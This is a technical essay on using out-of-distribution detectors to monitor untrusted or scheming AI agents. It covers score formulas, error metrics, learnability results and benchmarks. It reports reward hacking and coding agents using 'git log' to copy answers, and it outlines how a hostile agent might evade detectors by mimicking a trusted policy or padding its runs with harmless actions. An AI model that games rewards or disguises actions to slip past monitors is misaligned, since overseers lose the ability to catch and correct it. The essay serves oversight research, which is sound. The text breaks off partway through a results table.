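# Out-of-distribution detectors as safeguards against an adversarial or scheming agent

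## What out-of-distribution detection is, and the case for using it on an untrusted agent

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a group of statistical methods for identifying cases that differ from data taken as normal. Most come from work on image classifiers. A network trained to sort photographs into dogs, horses and trucks must still output one of those labels when given a picture of a house number, and it often does so with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the network and flags such pictures so that a person or a more cautious program can deal with them.

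Researchers have since applied the same methods to AI agents, systems that act over many steps, for example by editing code, operating other software or steering a machine. The idea is that a dangerous act will stand out against a record of ordinary ones. This is plausible for an agent that malfunctions. An agent that deliberately works against its operators is a harder case, because it has a reason to make its dangerous acts look ordinary and may have the skill to do it.

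### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector starts from a reference distribution, the source of normal cases. Anything from another source counts as out-of-distribution. Operators have only a sample from the reference distribution, such as a training set of images or a log of an agent's actions over some months. They fit the detector to the recorded cases they accept as normal, which make up the reference behaviour.

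The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal detector as a function g(x) that equals 1 if the case x belongs to the reference distribution and 0 if it does not. Working detectors approximate g by computing an OOD score, a number that rises with how unusual the case is, and flagging the case if the score exceeds a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice of setting the threshold so that a high share of normal data, typically 95%, is not flagged. This requires no examples of anomalies. It keeps the false positive rate, the share of normal cases that the detector flags, at about 5% as long as future normal cases resemble the sample, but it does not determine how many anomalies the detector misses.

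Suppose, for example, that twenty normal runs of an agent score the even numbers from 2 to 40. Of twenty anomalous runs, ten score 50, nine score 31 and one scores 7. Flagging every run that scores above 39 catches ten anomalies and flags one normal run, a false positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 30 catches nineteen anomalies, or 95%, but also flags five normal runs, which raises the false positive rate to 25%.

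AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random anomalous case scores as more unusual than a random normal one. In the example, the anomalous run scores higher in 338 of the 400 pairs of one anomalous and one normal run, so the AUROC is 84.5%. Guessing gives 50%. Even with this AUROC, a threshold low enough to catch the anomalous run that scored 7 would flag seventeen of the twenty normal runs. One such miss in twenty may be tolerable if anomalies arise by accident, but an adversary chooses which kind of anomaly to produce and would choose that kind whenever it could.

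Many papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate when the detector correctly identifies 95% of positive cases. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal cases that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) counts normal cases as positive, as do Sun and colleagues, so its FPR95 is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it passes 95% of normal cases. For the same detector and the same forty runs in the example, the first definition gives 25% and the second gives 50%.

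Because of this difference, some published FPR95 figures can't be compared. For one simple detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper on outlier exposure reports an FPR95 of 34.9% and the paper on energy reports 51.0%, but the first figure measures false alarms and the second measures misses. The test sets also differ. AUROC avoids the problem of definition because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

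### Five families of score

In the formulas below, a higher s(x) means a more unusual case, though some of the original papers use the opposite sign. The oldest formulas are still in use. *MM++* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, evaluates the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores among other methods.

The maximum softmax probability uses only the output of a classifier. For each class j the network produces a number fⱼ(x), called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The score is the negative of the largest probability:

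s(x) = −maxⱼ [ exp fⱼ(x) / ∑ᵢ exp fᵢ(x) ]

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's highest class probability to detect unfamiliar inputs, as a baseline for other methods to beat. They considered these probabilities poor measures of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave its predicted class a probability of 91% when shown random noise. But familiar inputs still tend to get higher values than unfamiliar ones, which is enough for a detector. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and photographs of scenes as the anomalies, the AUROC was 95%.

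The energy score takes the same logits and combines them differently:

s(x) = −T · log ∑ᵢ exp( fᵢ(x) / T )

T is a constant called the temperature. When T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals this energy plus the largest logit. The softmax score therefore cancels out the overall size of the logits, which tends to be greater for familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number, whose softmax probabilities were nearly identical at 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of out-of-distribution images, the average share wrongly accepted as familiar fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy.

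Mahalanobis distance looks inside the network. Let h(x) be the features of x, meaning the values that a hidden layer computes for it, let μⱼ be the average features of class j in the reference data, and let C be the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Then

s(x) = minⱼ ( h(x) − μⱼ )ᵀ C⁻¹ ( h(x) − μⱼ )

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how much normal cases vary in each direction. A shift of a given size therefore adds more to the score in directions where normal cases vary less. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes the distance at several layers and combines the results in a weighted sum.

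The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test for this and found that the features failed it, so they dropped the assumption. Their nearest-neighbour score scales the features to length one, giving a vector z, and measures the distance to the k-th closest vector z₍ₖ₎ in the reference data:

s(x) = ‖ z − z₍ₖ₎ ‖

With k = 50 on CIFAR-10, 29% of foreign images slipped through on average, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network.

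The last family estimates the probability density p of the reference data and scores a case by its negative log-likelihood:

s(x) = −log p(x)

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the proposal to detect unusual inputs by their likelihood to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. One simple way to estimate likelihood is to place a small bump of probability on every recorded case and add the bumps up; modern versions train a neural network to estimate it. Likelihood is the most direct measure of how unusual an input is, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that deep density models can give images unlike their training data a higher likelihood than familiar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model learns to reconstruct normal cases and the reconstruction error serves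 as the score.

### What there is to score in an agent

An image classifier labels one picture at a time, whereas an agent repeatedly observes and acts. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained model, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. A trusted policy is one whose behaviour people have checked and accept as a standard of comparison. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term for a policy that humans have verified performs acceptably, though not necessarily as well as possible. An untrusted policy is one that its operators must assume is capable of deliberately acting against them, whether or not it is actually hostile. A scheming agent is a hostile one that pursues aims its operators would reject and hides that it does so. A control protocol is a set of checks meant to keep an untrusted policy safe to use even if it is hostile, and an OOD detector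 could be one of those checks.

The detector can examine the agent's observations, its action given an observation, a whole trajectory, or the internal activations of its network. The agent can influence each of these to a different degree.

Observations come mostly from the outside world, so the agent controls them least directly, though it still influences them. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) stress in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), that a policy helps generate its own future inputs, because each action changes the next state. For example, an agent with a web browser chooses which pages to open. Scoring observations mainly shows when an agent has entered conditions nobody prepared it for, but an agent can also do something terrible in familiar conditions.

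To score an action given the observation, the operators need to know roughly what a normal agent would have done in the same situation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* uses a trusted policy as the reference. At each step, the detector measures the distance between the trusted and untrusted policies' distributions over possible actions, then takes either the mean or the range of these distances across steps. If a hostile agent copies the trusted policy on 99 steps out of 100 and departs sharply from it on the other, the mean hardly changes, but that one step can determine the range. An agent also controls its actions more completely than anything else, so it can copy the trusted policy for as long as that suits it.

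Mittag and colleagues define a trajectory as a sequence of states, actions, rewards and next states, and the detector assigns a score to each step. The score may depend on a single state, a state and action together, a transition between states, or a window of recent steps. Some anomalies can't be detected from a single state. In one test on a simulated lunar lander, they replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation was a normal state of the lander, so a detector could find the fault only by comparing the observation with the preceding steps or actions. The best of eight detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.70.

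For an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the trajectory is mostly text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, represent each step as a thought, an action and an observation. They built a set of more than 60,000 labelled trajectories, half of them anomalous, and trained their detector on most of it, keeping a tenth for testing. Their detector is a classifier trained on known errors, so it isn't strictly an OOD detector, but an OOD detector could use the same format. Other detectors first reduce the text to a few numbers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one representation that counts how often the agent calls each tool that appears in the training data, and another with ten features such as trajectory length, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write something. Such summaries can lose important information.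 Under the first representation, a run in which the agent uses only tools absent from the training data becomes a row of zeros. An agent can also influence most of what these features measure by adding harmless calls, splitting a task into ordinary-looking pieces or writing bland thoughts, though it has less control over what the tools return.

Activations are the numbers computed inside the agent's own network, and Lee and colleagues' method of scoring hidden layers applies to them with little change. An agent does not write its activations as it writes a tool call, but they depend on its training and on the text it has already produced, so it could in principle influence them. Experiments on image classifiers cannot show whether an agent could do this deliberately, because a classifier has no intentions to conceal.

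Softmax and energy scores have another problem if the operators compute them from the untrusted policy's own output probabilities, because the agent being monitored then produces the data used to monitor it. Using a separate network or a trusted policy avoids this, but the resulting detector may have a poorer model of the task than the agent does.

### The case for the safeguard

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made an early and influential case for such detectors. They compared the care that powerful machine-learning systems will require to that taken with nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, and described anomaly detectors as a crucial tool for organisations that run such systems. A detector can warn operators of a hazard and switch the system to a fail-safe policy while a person looks at the case. It does not depend on a list of known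 dangers. This matters a lot when the danger comes from people, because someone who wants to misuse a system has every incentive to try a new method. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that detectors could monitor an agent's behaviour for unexpected activity and help decide when to stop it.

The same paper raises the main objection, which is that the detector might be evaded. Malicious users might use machine learning to evade it, and an agent might become covert without any malice, simply because deception earns it more human approval. The paper cites two precedents: digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when observed, and cars that Volkswagen designed to get past emissions monitors. It leaves the problem to future research.

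The motive has, if anything, become stronger now that LLMs monitor other LLMs. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe a coding benchmark where some agents used the command "git log" to find the correct answer in the project's version history, then copied it. When the researchers showed one such action to an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, it classified the command as a routine step. It recognised the cheating only after they gave it a report of the problem. Their tool instead compares groups of agents, or of tasks, and highlights actions that are more common in one group than in others. On another benchmark, Commit0, it highlighted a cluster of version-history commands from the model MiniMax-M2.5, although nobody had told it to look for them. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Zhong and colleagues note that many unusual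 patterns are legitimate differences in strategy, so they leave the verdict to a human reviewer. Their method also relies on the bad behaviour being more common in one group than in another, and nothing in these cases suggests the agents were trying to blend in.

Examples like these support using out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard against a hostile agent only if four premises are all true.

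1. Dangerous acts differ from reference behaviour in something measurable. The difference need not lie in the act alone. "Git log" is an everyday command, and what set the cheating apart was its place in the run and the use that the agent made of the result. If a harmful act matches the reference behaviour in every respect that the operators can record, no score will separate the two.

2. The score captures that difference. A measurable difference is of no use if the detector measures something else, as when a count of familiar tools leaves out the unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this the central challenge of the field in 2021: existing methods had trouble finding representations that work for anomalies nobody has yet seen.

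3. The agent cannot remove the difference at a cost it would accept. The cost might be delay, extra effort, or a smaller harm than the agent wanted. Research on image classifiers usually limits the adversary to tiny changes in a picture, but an agent is free to pick an entirely different sequence of actions if that sequence serves its purpose and passes the detector. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* adds that developers who include a detector in an agent's training should expect the policy to optimise against it. Good results on undisguised behaviour do not support this premise, and most results may be of that kind. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, judges that evaluations of runtime detectors are likely to take place in controlled conditions and not against adversaries who adapt.

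4. Flags come early enough, and are few enough, to act on. *TrajAD* checks the trajectory at fixed intervals, halts the agent before its next step and returns it to the state before the error. That works for a mistaken edit to a file. It does not work for a message that the agent has already sent. Too many flags are as bad as late ones, because operators who face constant false alarms stop responding to them, and where attacks are rare nearly every alarm may be false. At a false positive rate of 5%, an agent that takes 10,000 normal actions a day produces 500 false alarms a day, and somebody has to read them.

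## Why unusual and harmful are different properties

An OOD score measures how unusual a case is, but whether the case is harmful depends mostly on its consequences. The first two premises, that dangerous acts differ measurably from reference behaviour and that the score captures the difference, can therefore fail even when an honest agent makes mistakes.

### Four kinds of action

Take an agent that pays a company's suppliers. Its actions fall into four groups:

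| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | It pays a regular supplier's monthly invoice. | It makes the same routine payment, but to the wrong account. |
| **Unusual** | It calls a new payment function for the first time, after a software update. | It deletes the record of past payments. |

A perfect detector of unusual actions would flag every unusual action and no usual ones, so its AUROC for telling the two apart would be 100%. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 9,900 are usual and 100 unusual, and that ten of the usual actions and five of the unusual ones do harm. The detector would raise 100 alarms, 95 of them about harmless actions, and miss ten of the fifteen harmful actions.

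The misdirected payment shows why a better detector would not help. Suppose the supplier has changed banks, but nobody has opened the letter announcing it. The agent looks up the account number in the supplier file, as it does every month, and sends the usual amount to the old account on the usual day. The log entry matches last month's except for the date, so no score can separate the two payments, regardless of how much data the operators collected or which network they trained on it.

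The operators could record more, such as the date when someone last confirmed each account number. But someone would first have to recognize outdated account numbers as a danger, and then a simple rule against paying unconfirmed accounts would work just as well. Much of the appeal of anomaly detection is that it doesn't require a list of known dangers.

The new payment function causes the opposite error. The detector flags every call to it because the log contains nothing similar, although the change is harmless. The operators can refit the detector to data from after the update, but a person first has to decide that the new behaviour is acceptable, and the score can't be used to decide that.

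### Surprises for a robot arm

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how much unusual and unsafe conditions overlap for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent is much simpler than the language-model agents now in use, but harm is easy to define in this experiment. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and move it to a target. A run counted as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. The researchers trained the policy in one environment, froze it, and then ran it 100 times each in that environment and five altered versions of it.

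| Environment | Runs that reached the target | Runs with a critical drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99 | 0 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Box moving at constant speed | 44 | 68 |

All 500 runs in the altered environments were out-of-distribution, and 198 of them included a critical drop. A detector that recognised every alteration would therefore have flagged 302 runs in which nothing dangerous happened.

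Haider and colleagues tested three detectors. One compared single states with their nearest neighbours in the training data, another predicted the next several states from the preceding ones, and the third, PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action. When the researchers labelled every step in an altered environment as anomalous, all three detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.90.

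They then scored the detectors on whether an alarm would have prevented harm. For each run with a critical drop, they recreated the starting conditions and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until they found the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the drop. An alarm counted as correct only if it came by then. With thresholds set on normal runs, the detectors caught between 52% and 65% of the preventable drops on average, with false positive rates between 81% and 85%. Some of the misses were alarms that came too late. The false alarms are more relevant here, because the policy could cope with most of the altered conditions. Haider and colleagues concluded that OOD detection is too sensitive and not specific enough to show operators whether a situation is an actual threat.

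The heavy box is also an example of a harmful fact missing from the record. The arm's observations were 25 numbers describing the position and motion of the gripper and box, plus the target location, but they did not include weight. A heavy box at rest therefore looks the same as a light one until the arm tries to lift it. The two detectors that used only states caught 10% and 13% of these drops in time. PEDM caught 43%, because it could compare what the arm did with how the box responded. A hidden fact thus sometimes leaves a trace that the right kind of detector can find, although a wrong account number leaves none until the supplier complains.

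### Doubt and distance as substitutes for novelty

The common scores measure something other than novelty, even when novelty is what the operators want to find. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue this about detectors built on classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish them, but its training does not require it to learn the features that mark an aeroplane as neither.

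Softmax and energy scores depend on the classifier's doubt about which known class an input belongs to, and even familiar inputs can cause plenty of doubt. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand classes, show objects from several classes, and the networks were unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from other classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A classifier can also have no doubt about an unfamiliar input. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

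These cases are common. Across 14 image networks and three sets of foreign pictures, four scores of this kind missed over 60% of the foreign pictures on average when the threshold was set to pass 95% of familiar ones. The researchers also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The same scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions and more than 80% of those adapted from a question-answering set. An agent's doubts could mislead in the same way. For example, it may hesitate between two harmless wordings of an email but delete the wrong folder without hesitation.

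Distance-based scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, can also miss unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost coincided with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

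To find out how much of the error was avoidable, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector never has the foreign ones to train on. They argued that no method using those features could avoid the errors that remained. That claim is a little strong, because a nonlinear classifier might have avoided some of them. They also restricted Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that worked best for each foreign set. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one foreign set made detection worse on others. Operators can't choose the directions in advance if they don't know what the next anomaly will be.

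Li and colleagues went through the usual remedies as well:

- *Larger models.* These do better, and across 54 networks higher accuracy on ImageNet generally went with better detection. But the largest model in their scaling test, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD. Some of the best results came from networks whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD was made, so the "foreign" pictures were not very foreign.
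- *Outlier exposure.* This trains the classifier to be unsure about a sample of anomalies. It improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy or blurred pictures.
- *An extra class for anomalies.* A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
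- *Better estimates of the model's own uncertainty.* This kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but foreign inputs don't become any less foreign.

There is some disagreement about whether scale helps. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives more reason to think it does, using a signal other than a classifier's uncertainty. The evidence from Li and colleagues is strong against a universal detector but weaker against one designed for a particular kind of anomaly.

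### Why foreign data can have a higher likelihood

Estimating the probability density of normal cases can also fail, although it seems to avoid these problems because it does not depend on classes. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* found that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, gives a higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. This is partly because of how probability behaves in many dimensions, which affects even a perfect model.

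Consider a case x with d independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-likelihood is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, where ‖x‖ = 0. But the squared length ‖x‖² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so when d is large, nearly all samples fall in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the centre. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In that many dimensions, the shell has a radius of about 55, and the squared length at the centre is 39 standard deviations below the mean. Samples almost never fall near the centre, even though its log-likelihood is 1,536 nats higher than an average sample's, because density is probability per unit of volume and there is hardly any volume there.

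Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of a normal distribution over images, centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet samples from the distribution never resemble it.

Suppose that foreign cases come from a narrower distribution q, with the same centre and half the standard deviation. Their average squared length is d/4. Their log-likelihood under the reference density p is on average 3d/8 higher than that of normal cases, or 1,152 nats higher for an image of this size. A likelihood score would therefore rank practically every foreign case as more normal than every normal one, even though p is exactly the distribution of normal cases.

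A general identity shows when this happens. The average log-likelihood of foreign cases under p is

E_q[ log p(x) ] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how spread out q is, and the KL divergence KL(q‖p) measures how easily samples from q can be told from samples from p. Foreign data have the higher average likelihood whenever H(p) − H(q) is greater than KL(q‖p). In the example, the divergence is about 977 nats, so the two sources are extremely easy to tell apart, but the entropy difference is even larger. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses entropy to analyse the problem in this way.

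Real images show the same pattern. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, used likelihood to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers. A deep network had an AUROC of 0.16, far worse than guessing. A plain multivariate normal distribution had an AUROC of 0.02, so the failure does not require deep learning.

Deep networks do seem to add their own bias toward simple data when they estimate density. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of network. Smooth, plain images ranked highest, and for four of the networks the rankings correlated with how well each image compresses as a JPEG file (0.58 to 0.90). One network, iGPT, produced nearly the same ranking after training on a single complicated image as after training on the full set, with a correlation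 of about 0.95. DINOv2 was an exception, which the researchers attribute to the low resolution of the images. They offer no final theory of what causes the bias. In text, they found that repetitive strings with little meaning received high likelihood. If the same holds for agents' transcripts, a detector could rate an agent stuck in a loop as very normal.

The reversal may not affect every kind of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as rare in tables of numbers, and some detectors for agents reduce each run to a row in a table.

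### Typicality and its limits

If normal cases lie in a shell, a detector could check whether a new case lies there too. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test. For a batch of M cases, the batch counts as typical if

| −(1/M) ∑ₘ log p(xₘ) − H(p) | ≤ ε

Likelihood that is too high now counts against a batch as much as likelihood that is too low. The researchers estimated the entropy H(p) from the training data and set ε by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out normal data.

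The test works well when batches are large enough. With a density model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging 1% of normal batches. With one trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged 14% of pairs of handwritten digits and all batches of ten.

But a harmful act by an agent may well be surrounded by normal ones. Every foreign batch in these experiments contained only foreign cases, and mixing one foreign case with nine normal ones would pull the average back towards normal. Wang and colleagues tried a similar two-sided test on single images. With the deep network, the AUROC rose from 0.16 to 0.69 for house numbers but fell from 0.88 to 0.77 for photographs of faces, because the original one-sided score already worked well on faces. *SCOPED* (2025) also tests single cases for typicality, using a different statistic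 and a threshold calibrated on normal data.

Some out-of-distribution data pass the test no matter how large the batch is. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on faces and found that its likelihoods for CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value as for faces, so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting faces. Wang and colleagues construct an example for a model that expects sequences of independent random numbers with variance 1. They choose two numbers whose squares add up to 2 and repeat that pair for the whole sequence. The average square is exactly 1, so the sequence is typical by this measure, even though the repetition is obvious to anyone who looks. Their own test detects it by checking for correlations within the sequence.

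A sample is typical only with respect to some measure. In the high-dimensional normal distribution, the centre is highly atypical if one measures length. Li and colleagues point out that it is perfectly typical if one measures the average of the coordinates, since samples from the distribution also have an average close to 0. Someone has to choose the measure, and the right choice depends on which anomalies matter.

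Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density has the same weakness. If an invertible function f rewrites each case in new coordinates, its density becomes

p_new( f(x) ) = p(x) / | det ∂f/∂x |

An invertible change of coordinates preserves the information in the data but changes the density wherever it stretches or squeezes the space. Suppose an agent's payments range from $1 to $10,000 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they are recorded in dollars, a $1,000 payment has a hundredth of the density of a $10 payment, so it looks much more unusual. The two have equal density if the payments are recorded as logarithms. Le Lan and Dinh prove that under weak conditions some change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so that neither a likelihood score nor a typicality test can single out any case.

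Even if operators know p perfectly, they can't work out how likely an input is to be an anomaly without also knowing how anomalies are distributed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an anomaly rises with the ratio p(x | anomaly) / p(x), and p gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data centred at 0 and anomalies centred at 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses likelihood under the true density flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that treats larger numbers as more suspicious reaches 92.1%, the best possible. The second detector doesn't use the density, but it depends on the fact that anomalies tend to be larger than normal values, which operators could not have learned from a sample of normal data.

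### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses learning theory to make the dependence on anomalies precise. It considers a learner that sees only samples from the reference distribution and must then distinguish such samples from anomalies. Detection is called learnable, for a given set of possible pairs of reference and anomalous distributions, if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set.

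If the set contains all possible pairs of normal and anomalous sources, detection is not learnable for any class of detectors worth considering, because the two sources can overlap. When a case could come from either source, accepting it risks missing an anomaly and flagging it risks a false alarm. The best compromise depends on the anomalies, and the sample contains no information about them.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem, which covers pairs of distributions that never overlap. It applies when the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit), as is usual for neural networks. The class must also include detectors that accept infinitely many inputs and, for any given input, a detector that flags it. A corresponding theorem holds for AUROC.

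Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result. They allow any detector and require only non-uniform learnability, meaning the algorithm may take as many samples as it needs, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection can still be unlearnable even when the supports of normal and anomalous cases (roughly, the regions where each occurs) are disjoint. Any finite sample of normal cases leaves gaps, and anomalies might occupy any of them. If a detector flags everything in the gaps, it will flag many future normal cases, but if it accepts everything there, it may miss the anomalies.

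If a share α of all cases are anomalies, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair. With 10% anomalies, this lower bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that never flags anything.

Both papers also identify conditions under which detection works. Fang and colleagues show that, for the fully connected neural networks they study, detection of non-overlapping anomalies is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital logs meet this condition in principle, but there are so many possible logs that the guarantee has little practical value. When the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible reference distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can come close to the best result both on the normal data and on every kind of anomaly that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues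 conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri's conditions are more geometric:

| What the operators can assume | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| The supports are disjoint | Not in general |
| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes; with a sample size fixed in advance if the normal cases also fit in a region of known size |
| The supports are disjoint, and either density is smooth to a known degree | Yes, with the same proviso about sample size |
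| The supports are disjoint, and the normal region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in general, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the normal cases have a probability density | Yes, but in two or more dimensions no sample size fixed in advance is always enough |

These results make Garov and Chaudhuri somewhat optimistic, because real data may often satisfy one of the workable conditions. The method for the second row simply draws a ball of radius τ around every recorded case and flags whatever falls outside all the balls. But it can need an enormous log. If normal cases fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 5¹⁰ balls, or nearly ten million recorded cases.

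For an agent, the second row requires every harmful act to lie at least τ away from every normal one in the space the operators record. The misdirected payment fails this requirement because its distance from a normal act is zero. Other harmful acts may be far from normal ones, but the operators can't learn this from a log of normal runs. They have to get evidence from examples of bad behaviour or assume that the distance is large enough.

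## How well detectors flag bad behaviour that is not disguised

The rate at which a detector catches agents that aren't trying to evade it is roughly a ceiling on the rate at which it would catch hostile ones, because a hostile agent can always act openly and will disguise itself only if that works better. In nearly all the experiments below, neither the agents nor the people who made the anomalies were trying to evade detection.

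### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt ran an early direct test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers specified but badly on what they wanted. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but they reward high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks learn to stay stopped on the ramp, which keeps the highway fast but leaves the passengers stuck. The switch comes suddenly as the networks grow, so the smaller networks' behaviour gives little warning.

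Comparing an agent with a trusted policy should catch undisguised exploitation of a flawed reward, because policies that do this usually reach situations and take actions that are very unlikely under an ordinary policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes in a traffic example that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp.

To test the idea, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly. They trained policies of various sizes on five tasks, four about traffic and one in which the agent sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with the others', and the team left out ambiguous policies. The detector receives a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and must pick out the problematic policies without seeing the true reward.

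At regular intervals during a run of the unknown policy, it compares that policy's distribution over actions, P, with the trusted policy's distribution in the same state, Q. Pan and colleagues used two distances:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ ∫ ( √dP − √dQ )²

The two measures of difference between the policies are the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, although many textbooks use the second name for the square root of the quantity used here. Both are zero when the policies give every action the same probability. If the policies never choose the same action, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, and the Hellinger distance is 1. In the epidemic task, the agent can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions. Suppose the trusted policy keeps the level with probability 90% and raises it with probability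 10%, while the unknown policy keeps it with probability 10% and raises it with probability 90%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.37 nats and the Hellinger distance is 0.40.

In the traffic task, the detector makes a comparison every ten steps over five runs of 270 steps each. In the epidemic task, it makes one at each of 200 steps over 32 runs. Each comparison produces a distance, and the policy's anomaly score is the mean or the range of these distances.

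| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | AUROC, mean Jensen-Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
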